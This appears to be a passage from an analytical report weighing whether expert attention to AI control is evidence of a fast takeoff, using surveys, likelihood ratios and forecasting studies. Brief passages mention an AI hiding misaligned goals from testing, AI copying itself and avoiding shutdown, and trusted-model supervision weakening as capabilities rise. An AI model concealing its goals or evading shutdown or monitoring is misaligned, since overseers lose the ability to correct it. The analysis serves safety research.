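The same person should think a fast takeoff much more likely if attention becomes high. In the 0.3 version, high attention has a probability of 0.7 if a fast takeoff is coming and 0.1 if it isn't, so seeing it would raise their probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 75%. In the 0.8 version, it would raise it to 46%.

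### Etzioni's survey and the reassuring view

There is a good case for the reassuring view. AI researchers understand the technology, many of them could move to safety research without retraining from scratch, and a disaster would hurt them and their families too. If most of them still work on something else, they probably don't expect a disaster soon.

The best recent data for this view come from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), which surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11%, and 5% named hype. Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks. The paper concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

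However, the question about worries allowed only one answer. A researcher who gave a fast takeoff a 20% chance might still name misinformation, because it is already doing harm. Only 7.6% of those invited took part, and the survey is more than two years old. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people slightly further away. If that is true of AI, many researchers who don't mention a fast takeoff may simply be unsure about it.

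In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, cited his own survey as grounds for reassurance. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent one question to 193 of its fellows, who are among the most distinguished people in the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

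Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He wrote in MIT Technology Review that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. He had inferred their views on that from their answers about a date. Russell had taken part in the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known advocates of work on the control problem as someone who saw no threat.

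They added that the same answers would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Müller and Bostrom had also asked the most-cited AI researchers directly about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effects would be bad on balance or extremely bad.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey could show, and Etzioni did not dispute the point about Russell in his published response. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and said he still disagreed with them on many details.

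But their own figure doesn't show that experts expected a fast takeoff, either. The same group of most-cited researchers gave a median probability of only 5% to a takeoff within two years. A researcher can worry about AI without expecting a fast takeoff, or expect one and not work on control, perhaps because they think control will be easy. Attention is therefore a poor measure of beliefs about takeoff speed, even when it is a good measure of concern.

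Lists of famous names don't help much either, because there are thousands of AI researchers and either side can compile a long list. Naam had once listed AI researchers on the sceptical side, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied with a list of equally prominent researchers who had warned about the risk.

### Calm people in a room full of smoke

Yudkowsky thinks experts would look calm either way. He argues this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in the *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped found. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when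 the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time.

We can turn these results into likelihood ratios, assuming that nobody reports smoke when there is none. Suppose an observer in the corridor, who can't see into the room, gives a 30% chance that there is smoke. If a lone student stays put, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.25) / (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7) ≈ 9.7%.

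If a student sitting with the two actors stays put, it falls only to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 27.8%.

That is almost exactly the effect of low expert attention in the 0.8 version above. The student knows just as much in both cases, but being in company makes a difference because each person sees that the others look calm and doesn't want to seem foolish.

Field and colleagues' interviews suggested that academics face a similar pressure. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building. He thinks nothing will make it similarly acceptable to act on concerns about advanced AI, since people will always be able to argue about whether a given advance is a warning sign.

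Yudkowsky also doubts that most experts could see the danger coming, even if they were free to speak. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. If people at the front of a field can be so wrong, he argues, researchers with average knowledge have little chance of predicting a breakthrough, because its date depends on the most advanced project and they don't know what the people working on it know. Dafoe and Russell make a similar point with Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

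Yudkowsky accepts that these cases come from a long history in which experts were also often right that something was far away. He claims only that experts said "fifty years" both when the invention was fifty years off and when it was two years off, which is what a likelihood ratio near 1 means. His examples all concern when an invention will arrive. Takeoff speed should be even harder to foresee, because it depends on how AI will behave at a level of capability it hasn't yet reached.

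He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, an unexpected advance brought the score closer, though not to 80%. This is an anecdote, and the forecaster had not yet been proved wrong, but it suggests that the panel's confidence about the distant future was not based on a detailed picture of the next few years.

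Katja Grace, whose surveys of AI researchers appear above, agrees with about half of the essay. Grace (2021) objects that even real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though a real alarm was ringing. In her account, people usually escape danger because evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few brave people speak first, which makes it less embarrassing for the rest. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it.

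If Grace is right, expert attention carries some information, but it arrives late and understates the danger. Events since 2017 fit her account better than Yudkowsky's. He predicted that even in the last years before human-level AI, sceptics would point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, the share of conference papers on safety has grown quickly, and Hinton and Bengio have put their names to a paper on the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the argument, and people still disagree about what the advances mean.

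### Why researchers do or don't work on control

Knowing why so few researchers work on control would help us judge whether 0.8 or 0.3 is closer to the truth. Interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022 provide some evidence. At some point, 55 of them accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Thirty of those 55 had not heard of AI alignment before. Only two of the 97 described their field as long-term AI safety.

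The interviewer asked 55 of them whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, and many wanted a more specific research question or some incentive. The others mostly said they had different interests and skills, were not at the forefront of alignment research, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Few of these reasons relate to how likely a fast takeoff is.

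The sample overstates this, though, because the interviewer tended not to ask people who thought advanced AI would never happen or who rejected the arguments. These are the people most likely to stay away because they see no danger. Still, 55 people accepted the argument and only two worked on the problem. Five or six months later, 51% of the participants who responded said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work. It would be rash to give an 82% chance that researchers who saw danger would move in large numbers.

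Other influences on the size of the field also have to pass the test of the likelihood ratio. They make attention informative only if they would be stronger before a fast takeoff than before a gradual one:

- **Funding** mostly fails this test. Yudkowsky recalls that his institute was starved of money in its early years, when it depended on donors who already shared its concerns. A rich donor who becomes convinced can double a small field in a year without anyone having learned anything about AI.
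- **Careers** can push in both directions. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* grants that critics have a fair question when they ask whether people who make a living from AI, or from protecting the public from it, can avoid exaggerating. But far more people make a living from building AI than from making it safe, and they have a reason to play the danger down.
- **Publicity** follows events that people can see, such as a book or a popular chatbot. A new chatbot is some sign that AI is improving, but says little about what will happen after human-level AI.
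- **Tractability**, meaning how easy it is to make progress on a problem, probably explains much of the recent growth. University researchers can now run safety experiments on capable language models, which they couldn't do in 2019. Rapid progress in AI makes this work easier, and rapid progress is somewhat more likely if a fast takeoff is coming, so here attention carries a little information.

Many AI researchers are also barely familiar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the claim that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals are. Among academics, 70% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Researchers who have never considered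 an argument cannot have rejected it, so their absence from research on the control problem is weak evidence about whether the argument is correct.

Field found that people who knew the safety literature were more worried, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the links are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in this belief (0.23 squared is about 0.05).

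The direction of causation is also unclear, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. The sample included safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs and mostly took those jobs because they were worried. Only about 10% of those invited took part. In the only part of the survey designed to change what participants knew, they read a short passage by Russell or another writer, and their opinions hardly changed.

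### Self-selection and counting one belief twice

People who expect a fast takeoff are more likely to choose to work on the control problem. In the early online discussions that produced the 1% figure attributed to Hanson, one contributor said that everyone they knew at Yudkowsky's institute thought a hard takeoff much more likely than Hanson did. Another replied that people who find a hard takeoff plausible are more likely to want to work there, and that the staff had probably heard more arguments for it than against it.

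Studies of the field have the same problem. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which draws on interviews with people in the field, acknowledges that every interviewee already accepted to some degree that AI could be an existential risk. In Field's survey, safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics.

This makes it easy to count the same fact twice. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 100 expect a fast takeoff. Suppose 40% of those 100 go into control research, but only 2% of the other 900 do. The field then has 40 + 18 = 58 members, and 69% of them expect a fast takeoff. An observer who treats the field's size and its members' beliefs as separate pieces of evidence counts the same 40 people twice, because they both enlarge the field and make up the 69%. They joined because they expect a fast takeoff, so the observer has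 learned at most that about 10% of researchers expect one.

Now suppose a donor doubles the number of jobs, so that 80% of the believers and 4% of the others join. The field grows from 58 people to 116, and 69% of them still expect a fast takeoff. Twice as many control researchers now give the warning, although nobody has changed their mind.

Self-selection also affects skeptics. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to spend years explaining why, so the arguments for a fast takeoff may be more developed than the arguments against it. And a professional forecaster who becomes worried may leave to work on reducing the danger, which makes the remaining forecasters less worried on average than the profession would otherwise be. Surveying the whole profession, as Grace and colleagues did, is a better way to learn what experts think than looking at who has joined which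 camp.

On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik plotted 23 people's views on takeoff speed against the number of years they had worked on commercial software as of 2014. People with long experience tended to expect a gradual takeoff. Matt Mahoney, with 30 years in software, thought automating the economy would take decades of global effort. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had done little or no commercial programming, expected a fast takeoff.

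There were exceptions. Richard Loosemore, who had written his first commercial software 32 years earlier, expected a rapid rise. Christiano, who was still a graduate student, thought such a rise very unlikely.

Tomasik warns against relying on his chart, which a believer in gradual takeoff might cite to show that people who know how hard software is don't expect a fast one. He made it in a few hours, using people whose opinions he happened to know. He guessed some of the positions. He assumed that Elon Musk expected a fast takeoff because Musk was very worried and thought human-level AI was only a few years away, and he counted only about 20 of Bill Gates's 33 years at Microsoft because Gates spent much of that time on business. The chart leaves out academic programming, and more than a few years' experience may add little insight anyway. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Tomasik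 that being too close to something can hide the bigger picture, and that Uber drivers are rarely worried about self-driving cars.

The chart may also reflect which group people belonged to more than how much experience they had. Tomasik describes two camps at the time. People around Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes were mostly in their twenties and thirties and expected a fast takeoff. The camp around older futurist organisations had more people in their forties and fifties and expected a gradual one. Older people have had more time to write software, so the chart would show the same pattern even if experience made no difference and people simply agreed with their friends. Tomasik's most important caveat is that a gradual takeoff could also be dangerous.

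### Eight weeks of argument

If most experts pay little attention to control because they don't know the arguments, learning the arguments should bring people's views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued with each other online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

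The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 25% and ended at 20%. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. The best question they found that would be settled by 2030 was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

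These sceptics' low concern, at least, did not come from ignorance, which supports the reassuring view and counts against Field's suggestion about unfamiliarity. But the worried participants also stayed worried after hearing the best objections, so familiarity with the arguments doesn't reliably lead to either view. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and 22 are too few to represent AI experts in general. The worried ones came through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and through the effective altruism movement, so self-selection affects this study too.

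The participants were forecasting a catastrophe rather than a fast takeoff, but much of their disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived.

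If starting points like these determine who works on control, the size of the field mainly reflects how many people hold each one. Comparing forecasting accuracy would be a better way to choose between them, but that hasn't worked so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts from an earlier tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

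### The alarms of 2014 and 2026

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues also provides the best argument for treating rising attention as a warning. Participants in both groups said that one of the most informative signs would be whether their own colleagues changed their minds. The institute's researchers think this is probably because when someone with good judgement changes their mind, it suggests that surprising new information has come out. On this view, people can watch those who follow the technical papers instead of reading every paper themselves.

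This works only if new information changed those people's minds. The wave of concern in 2014 began with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which offered a careful argument that was new to many readers, but no new measurement of how fast AI could improve itself. Dafoe and Russell quote Bostrom as writing in the book that his case did not depend on AI being close to a big breakthrough. Yudkowsky, who welcomed the attention, classed the book and Musk's tweets as "sociological developments", separate from advances in AI such as AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go.

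A good argument can be a reason to change one's mind, but anyone who has read Bostrom's book can judge its argument directly, and the book's fame gives them no further evidence. Musk would have been about as likely to take an interest in the book whether AI was heading for a fast takeoff or a gradual one.

The alarm of November 2026 followed new evidence. After METR published its study of Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all and that he was "scared, sad, and angry", according to Mother Jones. Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Even in their circle, most people thought such extreme outcomes were more likely a few years away.

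The evidence was also mixed. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in how fast its own models were improving. Less dramatic findings like this tend to get less attention, so the amount of alarm doesn't reflect even the recent evidence well.

Here too, a reader risks counting one fact several times. Suppose METR's study is twice as probable if a fast takeoff is coming as it is otherwise (again, an invented number). The study should then raise an estimate from 30% to 46%. If the reader next hears three well-known people say they are alarmed, and treats each statement as separate evidence as strong as the study, the estimate climbs to 87%. But if all three were reacting to the study, the estimate should stay at 46%. Mother Jones notes that this world is small, and that Cotra, another of the most alarmed voices, is married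 to Christiano.

An expert's alarm adds evidence only if the expert knows something the reader doesn't. People who have read the unredacted version of METR's report might know something more, but Cotra has not read it. Christiano was speaking for himself, but he sits on OpenAI's board and may have seen internal evidence that outsiders can't check.

The person's earlier beliefs also matter. Someone who has warned of a fast takeoff for years would probably be warning of one now whether or not it was coming, so another warning from that person has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a long-standing sceptic had a 30% chance of changing their mind before a fast takeoff and a 5% chance otherwise, the ratio would be 6, and their change of mind alone would raise an estimated probability of fast takeoff from 30% to 72%. Christiano, who used to defend gradual takeoff, is closer to this sceptic than Kokotajlo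 is. However, he had already given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so the ratio for his alarm should be well below 6.

The growth of the whole field justifies a smaller adjustment, because publicity, funding and the arrival of models that researchers can experiment on would probably have made it grow anyway. If growth on this scale had a probability of 0.6 before a fast takeoff and 0.5 otherwise, it would raise an estimate of 30% to 34%. The field is also still small, which on the 0.8 version lowers the estimate by about two points. Someone who counts the growth as evidence for a fast takeoff should also count the small size as evidence against one, and together they leave the 30% estimate almost unchanged.

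## How attention changes the danger and where effort should go

Expert attention may be poor evidence about whether a fast takeoff is coming and still have a large effect on how much harm one would do. In the earlier example with invented numbers, learning that few researchers work on the control problem lowered the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 27.6%. Suppose also that a fast takeoff would end in disaster 20% of the time if researchers had studied the problem thoroughly, and 40% of the time if they hadn't. The chance of a fast takeoff that ends in disaster is then

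0.276 × 0.4 ≈ 11%,

compared with about 5.5% if the same takeoff came after thorough study. A reader who is slightly reassured by the first number could reasonably be alarmed by the second. Nobody has measured how much more research would reduce the danger, so the doubling is only an illustration.

Low attention before a takeoff matters most when there is no time to make up for it. The number of full-time technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow by about 26% during a one-year takeoff and about tenfold during a ten-year one, though people might join much faster in an emergency. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests that a sudden wave of interest would multiply the number of people working on safety as well as the number working on AI, so the ratio between them might not change. But he thinks newcomers to AI research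 would need years of experience to produce new insights, and the same is probably true of control research.

### Preparing for the case with the fewest people

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended aiming technical safety research at fast takeoffs, because in a fast takeoff the early work might be nearly all there was. In a slow takeoff, they expected safety researchers to have time to see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. They also expected concern to spread through society, as it has with climate change, and thought people might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Anything done in 2014 would be a tiny part of that total.

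Bostrom similarly suggested that activists might concentrate their planning on cases where governments recognise the importance of AI late, even if the activists think early recognition is more likely. A few well-prepared people could make a real difference in those cases, whereas governments that recognise it early will have far more influence than any individual. Tomasik, who quotes the passage, warns that people who follow either piece of advice should not slip from acting as if something will happen into believing that it will.

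Ord thinks self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026. He still wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for powerful AI arriving early.

### What one more person is worth

A small calculation shows how an unlikely scenario can deserve the most effort. Assume that 200 people will have worked on the control problem if takeoff is fast and 10,000 if it is gradual, and that the value of one more person is proportional to the probability of the scenario divided by the number of people working in it. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, one more person is equally valuable in both scenarios when

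p / 200 = (1 − p) / 10,000,

which gives p = 200 / 10,200, or about 2%. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 10%, preparing for it is worth

(0.10 / 200) / (0.90 / 10,000) ≈ 5.6 times

as much as preparing for a gradual one. At 1%, the figure that people attribute to Hanson for a runaway small project, it is worth only about half as much. Two people who both consider a fast takeoff unlikely could therefore disagree completely about what to work on.

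Dividing by the number of people makes sense if each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt (2015) defends this assumption in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* for problems whose difficulty is almost entirely unknown. If a solution is about as likely to need between 100 and 200 researchers as between 5,000 and 10,000, then going from 100 to 200 helps about as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, but adds 100 people instead of 5,000.

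The same assumption supports a different-sounding rule from Hanson, who told AI Impacts that people who study the future should divide their effort roughly in proportion to how likely each scenario is, with something extra for extreme consequences. In the example, the 200 people preparing for a fast takeoff are about 2% of the 10,200, so the division is already proportional if the probability of a fast takeoff is 2%. At 10%, a proportional division would need about 1,100 people preparing for a fast takeoff alongside the 10,000. Hanson's rule and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice can therefore agree if planners count the people who will join later. At 10%, a planner who counted only today's researchers would assign 90% of them to the gradual takeoff, which would get thousands more anyway.

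But the 2% threshold is fragile. It changes a lot under other assumptions that are also plausible:

| Change to the example | Probability at which the two are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Today's work is 1.5 times as useful in a fast takeoff | 1.3% |
| 600 people in the fast takeoff instead of 200 | 5.7% |
| Value falls with the square root of the number of people | 12% |
| Each person who joins now also makes the future field proportionally larger | 50% |

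The last change removes the fast scenario's advantage. If 200 people work on control today and one more joins, the field is 0.5% larger. If it stays 0.5% larger as it grows, it will have 10,050 people instead of 10,000 by the time of a gradual takeoff. Those 50 extra people add as much to the chance of success as one extra person among 200, so only the probabilities of the two scenarios matter. Real fields probably lie between this case and the original one, because a new researcher may train or inspire others but doesn't cause all later growth.

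Cotton-Barratt used two models that differ in much the same way. They compare AI arriving within two decades with AI arriving in the five decades after that, so they concern dates and not takeoff speed. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. Their median answers made early AI 0.22 times as likely as later AI, current work 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the total resources for later AI ten times as large. Multiplying these gives

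0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so extra work on the early scenario seemed about three times as valuable. In the second model, where work attracts more work, the later scenario came out about one and a half times as valuable.

Only five people estimated the difference in resources, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the first model's answer could be anything from about 0.5 to 10. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work were probably of similar value, with neither ahead by several orders of magnitude. He also warned that the assumption about doublings strongly affected the results.

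The assumption could fail badly if control needs some minimum amount of work. If nobody can solve the problem with fewer than 5,000 people, the 201st person achieves nothing in a fast takeoff, and effort should go to the gradual one or to preventing the fast one. But if 10,000 people would certainly solve the problem, one more adds nothing in a gradual takeoff, and effort should go to the fast one.

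Counting the people who work on control also misses what AI could contribute once it can do research. A company in the middle of a fast takeoff could put thousands of AI researchers to work on control within days, if it could trust them and gave them enough computing power. Early human work might then be most useful for establishing which AI systems can be trusted. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that many methods of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. These methods work less well when abilities rise quickly, because the gap between the trusted model and the new one is larger.

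The same research note also considers how good the future would be if people kept control, which the simple calculation leaves out. It compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and predicts a slower takeoff in the later cases. Its two sets of estimates put the value of that future about 30–50% higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very rapid takeoff makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. On these estimates, effort to prevent an AI takeover is worth less in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case, unless it reduces the risk by more.

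Forethought thinks it does for experienced researchers who can start at once, but not for funders, who need time to find and train people before they can spend large sums well. Forethought describes its numbers as rough guesses and says the order could have been reversed if it had made them on another day. Its more lasting point is that the best scenario to prepare for depends on whether someone is offering skills or money.

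### Planning for the likely case

Tomasik accepts that work on fast takeoffs might have more impact per person, but thinks fast takeoffs may be too unlikely for that work to take priority. If a gradual takeoff is very likely, shaping society's response to it early may also have large benefits. He does not accept Bostrom's suggestion that most early work on a gradual takeoff will become obsolete. Some mathematical results remain true whatever kind of AI appears, and early ideas can influence public debate for decades, as the *Terminator* films have.

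He also argues that a realistic picture of the future is useful for more than AI research. Someone deciding how to improve international relations or government needs to know what will probably happen, and a scenario with a 2% chance is a poor guide. He thinks it is generally better to improve one's probabilities than to refine estimates of how valuable success would be in each scenario. He gives the example of medieval philosophers, who would have achieved little by calculating which act of worship had the greatest possible reward, and more by asking whether God existed.

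That reply is strongest when the probability of a fast takeoff is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, since the choice in the example reverses between 1% and 10%. It is weaker for someone who already accepts the median expert answer of 10% or Forethought's estimate of 60% after full automation. Tomasik, who at the time thought takeoffs lasting months or less were pretty improbable, compromised by concentrating on cases where AI overtakes people within a few years.

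### Working too early

Hanson agrees that AI will eventually deserve a lot of effort, but he told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was probably too early, because people will know more later and money saved now can pay for more work then. He thinks useful work on preventing problems usually starts from concrete designs, whereas safety researchers were reasoning about systems that nobody knew how to build. To show how strange starting too early can be, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction.

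Hanson made an exception for the scenario Yudkowsky feared. If a takeoff happens suddenly, in one place, and nobody can influence it once it begins, then people have to act beforehand, and if they don't know when it will come, they have to act now. Hanson thought this scenario unlikely, but he called the argument "perfectly plausible" given the scenario. In online discussions he also accepted that a few people should always keep watch, so that they could warn the rest when a problem came closer.

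Ord had described the timing problem in more detail in July 2014. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, which he called nearsightedness. Specific research done early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because it might address the wrong risk or the wrong kind of AI, or because others would have done it anyway. Recruiting people, choosing a better direction and gaining skills are less affected by this, and an hour spent on them might produce a hundred hours of work later. However, some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't replace the missing years. Ord was unsure how important this last point was.

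Ord therefore favoured building the field first and doing most of the technical work later. He was using survey medians that put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years away. After he wrote the essay, Cotton-Barratt persuaded him that some technical work should start earlier, in case the danger came soon.

Much of the case for waiting has weakened since then. Researchers can now test ideas about control on capable models, which is the kind of concrete work Hanson wanted. The AI Futures Project also expects full automation of AI research in 2027. If that is right, recruiting students who will finish their training in 2031 is a poor way to prepare. But Ord considers such dates very uncertain. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives AI that could transform the world only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, with a median of 2038. A project that takes five years to produce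 results therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if such AI were certain not to arrive first, before allowing for the greater neglect of early work. He thinks the world prepares too little for early AI, while AI safety specialists may be betting on it too heavily.

Hanson also worried that if many people warn about AI long before it is dangerous, the public may have stopped listening by the time the danger is real. Even calibrated warnings would have this problem. If people correctly gave a fast takeoff a 10% chance, none would happen nine times out of ten, and most observers would conclude that the warnings had been wrong. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario for a precise prediction. Cotton-Barratt thought such embarrassment might also discourage researchers from spending twenty years preparing for something that would probably not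 happen.

This is a good argument for stating probabilities carefully, but a weaker one against research. A team that studies how to supervise a superhuman programmer needs funding and computers, but it doesn't have to tell the public that disaster is near. The harm from false alarms comes mainly from publicity, which is also the kind of attention most likely to affect how fast AI develops.

### Whether attention can change the speed of takeoff

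The calculations so far treat the probability of a fast takeoff as fixed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this was reasonable for someone choosing a technical research project, but a mistake for someone choosing a strategy, because strategies can change the probability. They thought people should generally push towards slow takeoffs.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated the difference with neuromorphic AI, meaning AI modelled closely on the brain. Someone who takes a fast takeoff as given should oppose neuromorphic AI, because its workings would be hard to understand and control. But the same difficulty may make it hard for the AI to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They concluded that people should perhaps prefer it. The distinction still holds, but the example is less convincing now, because today's language models are also hard to understand and companies are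 automating AI research with them anyway.

Attention can also make a takeoff faster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned that describing the power of self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it. Tomasik thought wider attention could speed up an arms race between countries or lead a frightened public to demand harmful measures, although public pressure might instead restrain the race, as opposition to nuclear weapons had. The leading companies are now trying to automate AI research, which fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's warning. But the companies also have strong commercial reasons to do so, so it is hard to know how much the warnings contributed.

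The takeoff could be slower if the leading company chose to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, informally polled an audience of about a hundred people on this, roughly 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked for a show of hands on how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop AI more safely. The typical answer was a lead of three months, with a third of it given up, which would leave one month for extra safety work. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, a Hungarian report, repeats his account from a podcast episode, The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026).

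Kokotajlo thinks even three months would be far too short to solve the control problem. He explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a clever AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too late, so testing would not reliably reveal every failure. Developers might also have to stop and repeat training several times on the way to superintelligence, and the delays would add up. He thinks a solution would probably take more than a year, and that people working without AI might not find one in ten.

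The poll is weak evidence about what companies would do, and it has no bearing on how likely a fast takeoff is. People who attend a talk by Kokotajlo are not a random sample of AI researchers, and only about 40 of them worked at the companies concerned. They could see each other's hands, so they may have influenced each other, as people did in the smoke-filled room. They were also guessing about decisions that chief executives would make, possibly under pressure from governments or investors. The report doesn't break down the answers, so nobody can tell whether company staff agreed with the rest, or whether the people who expected a three-month lead were the ones who expected a company to give up a third of it. At most, the poll suggests that one informed audience did not expect voluntary restraint to gain much time.

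If a company will not delay by more than a month while its rivals continue, a longer delay requires an agreement. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the forecasts would be wrong if the campaign succeeded. It would then be hard to tell whether people had avoided a real danger or responded to a false alarm.

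The AI Futures Project has also described what an agreement could look like. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a ban on rapid intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives around 2040. The project gives this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Suppose such an agreement would always prevent a fast takeoff, and someone gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance without one. At the low end of the range, the overall probability is

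0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%,

and at the high end it is 24%. If attention could raise the chance of an agreement from 5% to 20%, it would lower the probability of a fast takeoff by 4.5 points. That is nearly twice the 2.4 points by which low attention lowered it as evidence. The range reflects the forecasters' uncertainty, though, and campaigners may be able to move the real chance by much less.

"Slowdown" is also a relative term. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s, close to the one-year doubling in Christiano's test for a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories of an open letter on pacing AI want progress at least as fast as their opponents envision, and object only to far faster progress. An agreement might therefore require less sacrifice than "slowdown" suggests, but it would still have to stop companies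 from using their best AI to improve AI as quickly as they can.

An agreement to slow down could, if it failed, make the takeoff faster than if nobody had paused. Companies would keep building data centres while the agreement lasted, and Kokotajlo estimates that a race that restarted afterwards might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. His plan tries to prevent this by letting each side destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement breaks down, which could mean building them in third countries. Both governments would have to accept that arrangement in advance, which may be harder than agreeing to slow down.
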